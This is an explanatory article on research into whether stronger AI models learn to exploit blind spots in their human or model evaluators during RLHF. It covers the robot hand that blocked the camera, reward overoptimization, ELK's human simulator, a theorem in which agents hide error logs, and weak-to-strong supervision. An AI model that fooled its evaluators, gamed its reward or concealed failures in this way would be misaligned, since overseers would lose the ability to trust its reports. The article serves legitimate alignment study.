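# Do stronger AI models learn to exploit their evaluators' blind spots, and do small-model experiments show it?

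## How training on human judgement can reward convincing errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it to turn a language model, which at first can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. They don't have to write down what makes an answer good, as long as people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

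People sometimes approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong, and a training method that rewards approval then rewards the error. Safety researchers worry that a model more capable than its human judges will drift towards the errors those judges miss. They often study this problem with small AI models as the judges, but disagree about whether such experiments would reveal it.

### How RLHF works

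*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early and influential assistant trained on human judgement. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3, its large language model of the time, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the answer. In the last step, which involved no people, the assistant answered a different set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

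That last step is policy optimization. The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and training changes those probabilities. The reward model scores answers in place of people because the algorithm needs scores for far more answers than people could rate.

Raters usually compare answers and don't grade them one by one, since, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. To get from comparisons to a number, developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

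P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Under the formula, a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring it, and a lead of 3 raises that chance to 95%. Developers then fit the reward model so that its rewards make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so a high reward means that raters tend to prefer the answer, for whatever reason.

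The approach improved models a good deal. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, and on a truthfulness benchmark InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. So the answers raters like are often also true. But Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

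Policy optimization also penalizes moving away from the starting policy. In the usual form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out, the algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a constant times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the starting one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that it used to give rarely. Developers want the penalty because the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method has no separate reward model but aims at the same optimum, so the difficulty described here remains.

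### Truth, ratings and rewards

In a human study, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that wrong answers were more convincing after RLHF. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The ground truth is whether an output is correct, as established by a check the evaluator doesn't have, such as a panel of experts with no time limit. The human rating is one person's verdict, usually made in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic estimate of that verdict, normally the reward model's score.

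A program might sort lists correctly but crash when the list is empty. If the task includes empty lists, the program is wrong, but a rater who tries it on two ordinary lists approves it. A reward model trained on many such raters' judgements gives it a high score.

A reward model can mispredict how people will rate an answer, or the raters can themselves misjudge whether it is correct. The difference matters because people can catch the first kind of error by looking at the answers. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers that the reward model scores highly but people judge poorly. More ratings help with this kind of error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence that the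 developer allows from the starting policy or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A developer with little data should therefore keep the policy close to its starting point. More data lets the policy move further, but the allowable divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

But in their model and experiments, the preference labels come from the reward treated as true, with at most some random noise. The result applies to the gap between the reward model and the ratings. It doesn't help if the raters are consistently mistaken, because another 100,000 ratings from people who never test the empty list would only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more exactly.

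A blind spot is a kind of wrong output that an evaluator reliably approves. The evaluator is the person or model whose judgement provides the training signal. Wen and colleagues collect some likely human blind spots from earlier research: people take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Researchers can measure the effect of blind spots with the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves. The overall error rate differs because it covers all outputs and also counts correct ones that the evaluator rejects. A blind spot won't show up in either rate if the model seldom produces that kind of wrong output.

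Targeting the evaluator means any training or search that moves a model's outputs towards what the evaluator approves, whether or not it is correct. If a model produces a persuasive wrong answer by accident and the reward model scores it highly, the training algorithm makes similar answers more likely. The model doesn't need a goal of fooling anyone, or any representation of an evaluator. Search can have the same effect without training. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers from a model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

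*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) calls behaviour "deceptive" if it increases an evaluator's overestimate of the model and thereby improves the training objective. This definition is based on the behaviour's effects on the evaluator's beliefs and the score. A model that planned to mislead would be a further problem, but the arithmetic below doesn't assume such a plan.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator approves correct answers with probability 0.90, ordinary wrong answers with probability 0.30, and wrong answers in its blind spot with probability 0.95. The starting policy's answers are 60% correct, 38% ordinary wrong answers, and 2% wrong answers in the blind spot.

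This evaluator looks decent, since it misjudges only about 19% of outputs. It rejects 10% of the correct answers (6% of all outputs), and it approves 30% of the ordinary errors (11.4% of all outputs) and 95% of the blind-spot errors (1.9% of all outputs). Wrong answers make up 40% of all outputs, and the ones it approves make up 13.3%, so its false positive rate is 33%.

Now a developer trains the policy on the evaluator's approval. For the penalized objective above there is an exact answer to what the best policy looks like, which Rafailov and colleagues give along with its history:

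new share ∝ old share × exp(approval / b)

The constant b sets the strength of the penalty, so a small b means hard optimization. At the optimum, shifting a small amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so the reward minus b times the logarithm of (new share / old share) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the exponential. This is a standard result, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes such training as preserving the starting policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

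For simplicity, this example uses the probability of approval as the reward, whereas real reward models return preference scores on an arbitrary scale. The values of b therefore mean nothing outside the example. The example also assumes that the reward model copies the evaluator perfectly, so whatever goes wrong comes from the evaluator's own judgement.

When b is 0.1, the multipliers are exp(9), about 8,103, for correct answers; exp(3), about 20, for ordinary errors; and exp(9.5), about 13,360, for blind-spot errors. Multiplying these by the old shares gives 4,862, 7.6 and 267, which add up to 5,137. The new policy is correct 95% of the time. Ordinary errors fall to 0.1%, but blind-spot errors rise from 2% to 5%.

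By most standards this is a success, since correctness has risen from 60% to 95% and the evaluator's overall error rate has fallen from 19% to 14%. Yet the evaluator's false positive rate has risen from 33% to 93%, mostly because the errors it could catch have disappeared. If the blind-spot share had stayed at 2%, the rate would still have reached about 90%. The false positive rate can therefore rise even as the model improves. Wen and colleagues guard against part of this effect by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

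When b is lowered to 0.01, most outputs become blind-spot errors. The ratio of these errors to correct answers starts at 1 to 30. The evaluator approves the errors only slightly more often, by 0.05, but training multiplies the ratio by exp(0.05 / b). That factor was 1.6 at b = 0.1, but it is 148 at b = 0.01, which raises the ratio to almost 5 to 1. Only 17% of outputs are now correct, while 83% fall in the blind spot, and the evaluator misjudges 81% of outputs. Its average approval has still risen at every stage, from 67% to 90% to 94%, so a developer watching approval alone would think that lowering b to 0.01 had helped.

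A less able policy might also start with 60% correct answers, but with only one output in a million in the blind spot and the rest ordinary errors. With the same evaluator and b = 0.01, the factor of 148 raises the ratio of blind-spot errors to correct answers from 1 in 600,000 to about 1 in 4,000, and over 99.9% of outputs end up correct.

| Policy | Correct | Ordinary errors | Blind-spot errors | Average approval | Evaluator errs on | False positive rate |
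|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler policy, before training | 60% | 38% | 2% | 67% | 19% | 33% |
| Abler policy, b = 0.1 | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 90% | 14% | 93% |
| Abler policy, b = 0.01 | 17% | under 0.1% | 83% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
| Less able policy, before training | 60% | 40% | 0.0001% | 66% | 18% | 30% |
| Less able policy, b = 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0.02% | 90% | 10% | 95% |

Best-of-N sampling gives the same contrast. If a program draws 100 answers from the untrained, more able policy and keeps the one with the highest approval probability, it keeps a blind-spot error 87% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 answers is such an error. With the less able policy, the chance is one in 10,000.

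Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a similar example. His generator starts with two reasonable answers, each with a 49% share, and a rare third with 2%. The third is the least acceptable, but because of a spurious feature it earns a slightly higher reward than the best answer (0.64 against 0.62). Reward and real acceptability are positively correlated in the starting distribution, so the reward would pass a routine check. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the third answer's share rises to 100% and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

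### What an accuracy figure is worth

The evaluator in the worked example stays the same, but its error rate is 19%, 14%, 81% or 10% depending on which outputs it judges, and training changes those outputs. So an evaluator's accuracy before optimization doesn't predict its accuracy afterwards. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward model can predict well on the distribution its data came from and still fail on the one the optimized policy produces.

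*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several studies of real reward models in which accuracy at ranking answers often correlated poorly with the language model's performance after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training, although its scores are a strong guide to performance in best-of-N sampling. Neither paper measures human blind spots, and the correlation is poor partly because some reward errors do no harm in training or even help.

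Developers can test the evaluator again on what the trained policy produces. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and using them to train a new reward model, though most of their own comparisons came from policies that had only imitated demonstrations. Repeating this process corrects a reward model that mispredicts its raters' judgements, but if the raters approve the same blind-spot errors again, developers need a better check.

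A researcher who tested the evaluator against the less able policy alone, even at b = 0.01, would find nearly every output correct and might declare the evaluator safe to train on. The abler policy would then exploit its blind spot. In real training the contrast could be sharper than the formula suggests, because the algorithm learns only from outputs that the policy samples. In 100,000 samples, the abler policy would at first produce about 2,000 blind-spot errors. The less able one would have about a 10% chance of producing even one, so the algorithm would probably have no such error to reinforce.

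This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, under enough pressure, with b below about 0.004, the less able policy also produces more blind-spot errors than correct answers. Second, the example assumes that the more able policy starts with more blind-spot errors, which is plausible where an error needs skill to look right, as a coherent argument for a false conclusion does. The example also leaves out the additional correct answers that greater ability should bring, but including them wouldn't prevent the decline. A policy that starts with 90% correct answers and the same 2% blind-spot errors still ends up only 23% correct at b = 0.01.

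Some older evidence suggests that larger models do not exploit a flawed evaluator more than smaller ones do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the truth and the researchers optimized policies against imperfect copies of it. Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from the optimization, but the gap between apparent and true reward was very similar to that of smaller policies, and the true reward peaked at a similar distance from the starting policy. This result may not extend to human evaluators, because a small policy may find the flaws in a copied reward model as easily as a large one, while errors that get past a careful person may take more ability to produce.

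## 2017 to 2022: the first cases, and the theory of an evaluator who cannot see everything

### A robot hand in front of the camera

In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgments of which attempts looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that on screen it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) briefly mentions the case as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators, and later papers cite the same case.

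The training method was an early form of RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail, though its tasks involved other simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model and the policy trained at the same time. The instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip.

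A flat image carries little information about depth, so a hand holding a ball can look much like a hand in front of one. Even a careful rater would have picked the clip in which the hand seemed to hold the ball. The agent began with random movements, so presumably the hand passed in front of the ball by accident a few times. The raters' preference for those clips would have trained the reward model to score them highly.

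OpenAI corrected the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. More ratings from the old camera view would probably have favoured the same trick. More ratings did help with a different failure, which Christiano and colleagues found in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what makes good play, and it learned the rest from comparisons collected throughout training. DeepMind (2020), in a post on agents that satisfy a goal's wording but miss its purpose, attributes the grasping case to inaccurate human feedback.

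The 2017 method allowed for human error only as a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but the raters of the robot hand all had reason to make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a video can't see torque. Removing it was harmless in a simulation, but developers can't drop a requirement that matters just because their raters can't see whether a model meets it.

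OpenAI didn't report how often the hand fooled its raters, and it didn't compare weaker and stronger policies. The case shows that even a fairly simple agent can learn to exploit an evaluator's blind spot without anyone intending it.

### Two answers about ability

Two 2022 papers tested whether more capable policies exploit a flawed reward more, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four simulated tasks: steering cars through traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward to measure the policies and one or more flawed substitutes, or proxies, to train them. They tested nine proxies and varied the policy's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

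In their opening example, a policy controls cars that must merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small policies merge and slow the other cars slightly. Larger ones stop their cars on the slip road so that the traffic on the motorway never has to brake. This raises the average speed but leaves the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

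For five of the nine proxies, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of those cases, true reward fell abruptly once policies reached a certain size, a pattern Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Longer training, finer control and more accurate observations, each tested in a single task, also tended to lower true reward.

Abrupt falls are a problem for oversight because tests on smaller policies may give no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had checked. Each detector scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, in at least one of five settings.

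Some of the five failures don't much resemble fooling a judge. In the insulin task, larger policies reduced the patient's health risk and did worse only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. In the epidemic task, the larger policy kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average, but lost true reward because it imposed restrictions before the public could see a need for them, which the researchers counted as a political cost. The motorway case is a clearer failure, but a routine check might have exposed its proxy. Of the four settings where Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, the motorway was the only one where it was negative. They found exploitation elsewhere despite a positive correlation.

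In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI compared two GPT-3 policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They then trained a 12-million-parameter reward model on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They optimized both policies against the smaller reward model, first by reinforcement learning and separately by best-of-N sampling. The larger policy did not over-optimize substantially faster, although they had thought it might. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter reward model in place of the 12-million-parameter one gave similar results.

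The range of model sizes may explain part of the disagreement. The OpenAI policies differed in size by a factor of five, and even the smaller one was a capable language model. In the motorway task, Pan and colleagues' trusted baseline policy had a single hidden layer of four units. If exploitation begins at some threshold of ability, the two OpenAI policies could both have been above it or both below it.

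The policies also differed in their earlier training. Pan and colleagues trained theirs on the proxy alone, so any extra capacity went into scoring well on it. The OpenAI policies had already learned to imitate human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimization may mostly reweight such a policy's existing behaviors, in which case a larger policy would only be a better model of the demonstrations.

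Finally, the two groups measured different things. Pan and colleagues compared the true reward of trained policies of different sizes. Gao and colleagues compared the gap between apparent and true reward once the policies had moved equally far from their starting points. A larger policy could therefore earn less true reward in the first comparison because it optimizes harder, yet show no larger gap in the second. Gao and colleagues also found that the larger policy had moved less after the same number of training steps.

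Both results could be right if size matters mainly when it lets a policy find high-scoring behaviour that smaller policies miss. Only the larger policies learned to stop the car, even though stopping takes little skill, so size may have helped them discover this behaviour more than carry it out.

Neither experiment included a human evaluator. Gao and colleagues wrote that their design left out cases where a labeller chooses an option that only appears to match what they want, and cited the robot hand as an example. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and advised caution in extrapolating their results to systems that could.

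### A model that reports what people would believe

In their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a failure that would depend on the model's ability. They asked how people could get a model to tell them what it knows when they can't check the answer themselves.

In their example, an AI protects a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The central passage, quoted in the LessWrong post *Core Assumptions of ELK*, describes an AI that can carry out plans so complicated that people can't tell whether the diamond is safe or merely looks safe. The AI might have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera.

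The AI chooses plans with the help of a predictor, a model that forecasts what the cameras will show. To forecast well, the predictor must track events off camera. Suppose a thief fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one. The camera will show the same image as if nobody had come. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that earlier readings may still have led the predictor to expect the tampering. The predictor has learned to detect signs that the people watching don't know to look for.

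One proposal, as summarized on the reference site Longterm Wiki, is to train a second model, the reporter, to translate the predictor's internal representations into true beliefs that people can understand. People would ask the reporter whether the diamond is in the vault and train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. If the people who labelled the training cases were always right, both reporters give the same answers on those cases, so the training data can't separate the two. When the photograph is in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

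Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better than the direct translator. Better-informed labellers would catch more tricks, but a capable model could learn to simulate those labellers too. Developers also can't count on training to favour the direct translator as the simpler solution. The predictor may represent the world in concepts far from human ones, and translating these could be harder than predicting what a person would say.

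The robot hand could find a single working trick by chance, but a human simulator would need to predict people's beliefs across many situations, including ones absent from training. A weak model couldn't do that. A strong model that learned to do it would give false answers wherever it predicted people would be mistaken. Experiments with weaker models could miss this failure.

The argument is a thought experiment, however. It shows that human labels don't rule out a human simulator, but gives no estimate of how often real training would produce one. Later experiments on weak-to-strong generalization train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test the related question of whether the strong model copies the weaker model's mistakes.

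### A theorem about a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of an evaluator who sees only part of what happens. An agent takes a series of actions, and the resulting course of events has a true value, the sum of the rewards along the way. The evaluator sees only some trace of it, such as a log file. From this trace they form beliefs about what happened, expressed as probabilities, and they judge the trace by its apparent value:

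apparent value = sum over possible courses of events of (evaluator's probability for it, given the trace) × (its true value)

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares traces by the formula from the previous section, with apparent values in place of rewards. If each course of events always leaves the same trace, then standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policies with the highest average apparent value.

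The evaluator overestimates a course of events when its apparent value exceeds its true value, and underestimates it when the true value is higher. Averaging the size of these errors over everything a policy does, and counting zero where there is no error of that kind, gives the policy's average overestimate and average underestimate. The paper then defines two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

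- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a larger average overestimate and a higher average apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a smaller average underestimate and a lower average true value.

A policy that overjustifies gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but gives up too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

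Under the theorem, if RLHF would select a policy that isn't best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a best policy that RLHF would not select.

For any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimate minus average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. A larger overestimate together with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate together with the lower true value is overjustification.

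In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can also discard error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. A hidden failure carries an extra penalty, which can vary in the paper and is 1 point here.

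If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there (1 point in total) or tried CUDA and hid a failure (−5). An evaluator who considers these equally likely estimates the total at −2. If the agent logs the failure openly, both the true total and the evaluator's estimate are −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the estimate by 2 points but lowers the true total by 1.

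The table gives the averages for two probabilities of a successful installation. "Suspicion" is the probability that the agent hid a failure, as judged by an evaluator who sees a log that mentions only the drivers.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
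| 50% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy tries to install it and logs any errors. If the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, RLHF instead selects the policy that hides errors, because its apparent value is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the honest policy that logs them. The evaluator overestimates the error-hiding policy by 1.5 points on average, which makes this deceptive inflation. When suspicion exceeds five-sixths (about 83%), RLHF selects the honest policy.

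But suspicion isn't a general remedy. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator with 90% suspicion interprets the silence that follows as a hidden failure and underestimates this policy's value by 5.4 points. The result is overjustification, in which RLHF selects a policy that tries the installation despite its likely failure and logs the result. The evaluator judges that policy accurately, but its true value is −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping after the drivers.

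Lang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated human choices, and in this example the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. The simulated people behaved as the theory assumes, so the experiment confirms the calculation but doesn't test how real raters behave.

The theorem holds for any evaluator beliefs whose probabilities add up to 1, even if those beliefs are inaccurate or unreasonable. It therefore also covers a rater who sees everything but misreads it, for instance by reading a whole program and overlooking the bug. But it assumes that evaluators hold beliefs about complete sequences of events and average over them correctly, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic for real people.

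A stronger assumption is that the evaluator's beliefs depend only on the trace, not on the policy that produced it. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly without reading any logs. Real developers fall between these two extremes, since someone who discovers one hidden failure will read the next silent log more suspiciously. The model also leaves out agents that shape the trace directly by telling the evaluator what they did, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing.

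If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could correct for them when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where standard RLHF had gone wrong, and the correction produced the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case fit several reward functions. In the fourth case, the agent still hid its errors.

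The theory has no variable for the agent's general ability. It describes the policy that perfect optimization would reach, but an actual agent can hide failures only if it discovers how to discard error messages. Greater skill at the task doesn't remove the incentive to hide them. If the agent installed CUDA nine times in ten, an evaluator with 50% suspicion would still prefer the policy that hides errors, at 9.7 against 9.5. The loss in true value would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1, however, because there would be fewer failures to hide.

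## 2021 to 2023: small models take the place of human evaluators

In 2021 nobody had a model whose work was too advanced for even experts to check. Such a model would also have been hard to experiment on, because researchers can't tell whether a supervision method has worked unless they know which answers are correct. They therefore began to simulate the problem by pairing a model with a less capable evaluator. They withheld the correct answers from the evaluator, then used them to measure how well the evaluator had done.

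### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested working with models that already outdo many people at a particular task. Her design, which she called sandwiching, needs a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model through training, prompting or any other means, but they can't ask the experts for help or consult anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result only after the non-experts have finished.

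*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) repeats her example of medical advice. GPT-3 had memorized far more medical research than any one clinician, along with outdated studies and a lot of amateur opinion. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice. Clinicians could judge the result afterwards, but if they corrected the model along the way, the experiment would no longer resemble a future in which nobody has the expertise to correct it.

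Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first test of the idea, in a relaxed form. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five, so they had to rely on the model for much of the story's content.

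Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions each. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Because the sample was small and 100 questions leave a margin of error of several points, the gain over unaided work is more certain than the lead over the model.

The researchers also left one person out of the results for each task. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others, and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, compared with 49%. The exclusions are reasonable, because the design calls for evaluators less able than the model and both people had beaten it on their own. But they also show how hard it is to keep a human evaluator weaker than the model.

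The assistant in this experiment was also a fixed model that nobody had trained to win over these participants. They could ask it the same question twice and compare the answers, and its mistakes were not especially likely to pass that check.

### A small model as supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human evaluator with a small language model. The team, at OpenAI, was anticipating cases such as an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could review well enough to tell whether it is safe to run. A small model supervising a large one has the same kind of disadvantage, and researchers can choose how wide to make the gap, on any task with known answers, without recruiting anyone.

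The supervisor here doesn't talk to the stronger model or examine its work. It only provides labels for the stronger model, the student, to learn from. Each experiment takes three training runs:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
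3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task.

If the student learned only to imitate its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization is the name for what happens when it does better. Burns and colleagues measure it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

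PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In one side experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student, a much stronger vision model, reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A PGR of 100% would mean that the student did as well with the faulty labels as with correct ones, and a negative PGR would mean that it did worse than its supervisor.

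The measure is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 71.5%, a student that scores 67% has a PGR of −200%, although it is only three points below the supervisor.

For their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining GPT-4 took roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest model. In the results, "GPT-2-level" refers to a small model in the series with ability comparable to that of GPT-2, which was not itself included.

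The tasks fell into three families. The first was 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling with the data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. There, the "correct" label is a human labeller's choice between two answers, so if the labellers shared a blind spot, a student that reproduced it would score as accurate.

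### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on reward modelling

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Larger students recovered a larger share, so greater ability helped on these tasks.

Part of the reason may be that the large models needed little further training to do the tasks. Burns and colleagues found that, with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well as fine-tuned ones on many of the tasks. The supervisor's labels only had to indicate which question the student was supposed to answer. Some of the material had probably also appeared in pretraining, which the researchers acknowledge as one of the limits of the analogy.

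Results were worse in chess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. PGR fell as students got larger. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students play worse than they had before.

The researchers improved the chess results by adding two models of intermediate size between the smallest model and the final student. Each model labelled a new set of puzzles for the next larger one. This procedure, called bootstrapping, helped the larger students most. It brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

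In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the labellers' preferences. Even when they also stopped training at the best point, which they could identify only by checking against the correct labels, students recovered just 30 to 40% of the gap.

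This is the least encouraging result in the paper, because reward modelling is the step where human judgement enters RLHF. It suggests that a developer who trained a very capable reward model on ratings from much less capable people would get a model not much better than the ratings. The researchers concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They didn't train a policy against any of these reward models, so the experiments measure how well a student model predicts the right label, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit its mistakes.

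### The confidence loss

Their best results on language tasks came from changing what the student learns from. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target for each example is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes. The confidence loss replaces this target with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 if the student's current probability is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The researchers reset the threshold for every batch so that half the verdicts were 1, which makes sense because they had balanced the datasets between yes and no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

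Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student gives 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 30%. If α is 0.75 and the student's verdict counts as 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement.

At that weight, the target for an example the student has marked 1 can't fall below 75%, even if the supervisor gives that label a probability of zero. Most of the supervisor's influence must therefore come early, while α is still low and the student is learning the task. After that, the student trains largely on its own predictions.

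For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap. The "about half" quoted above is the paper's summary of typical results with plain fine-tuning, not the baseline for this pair.

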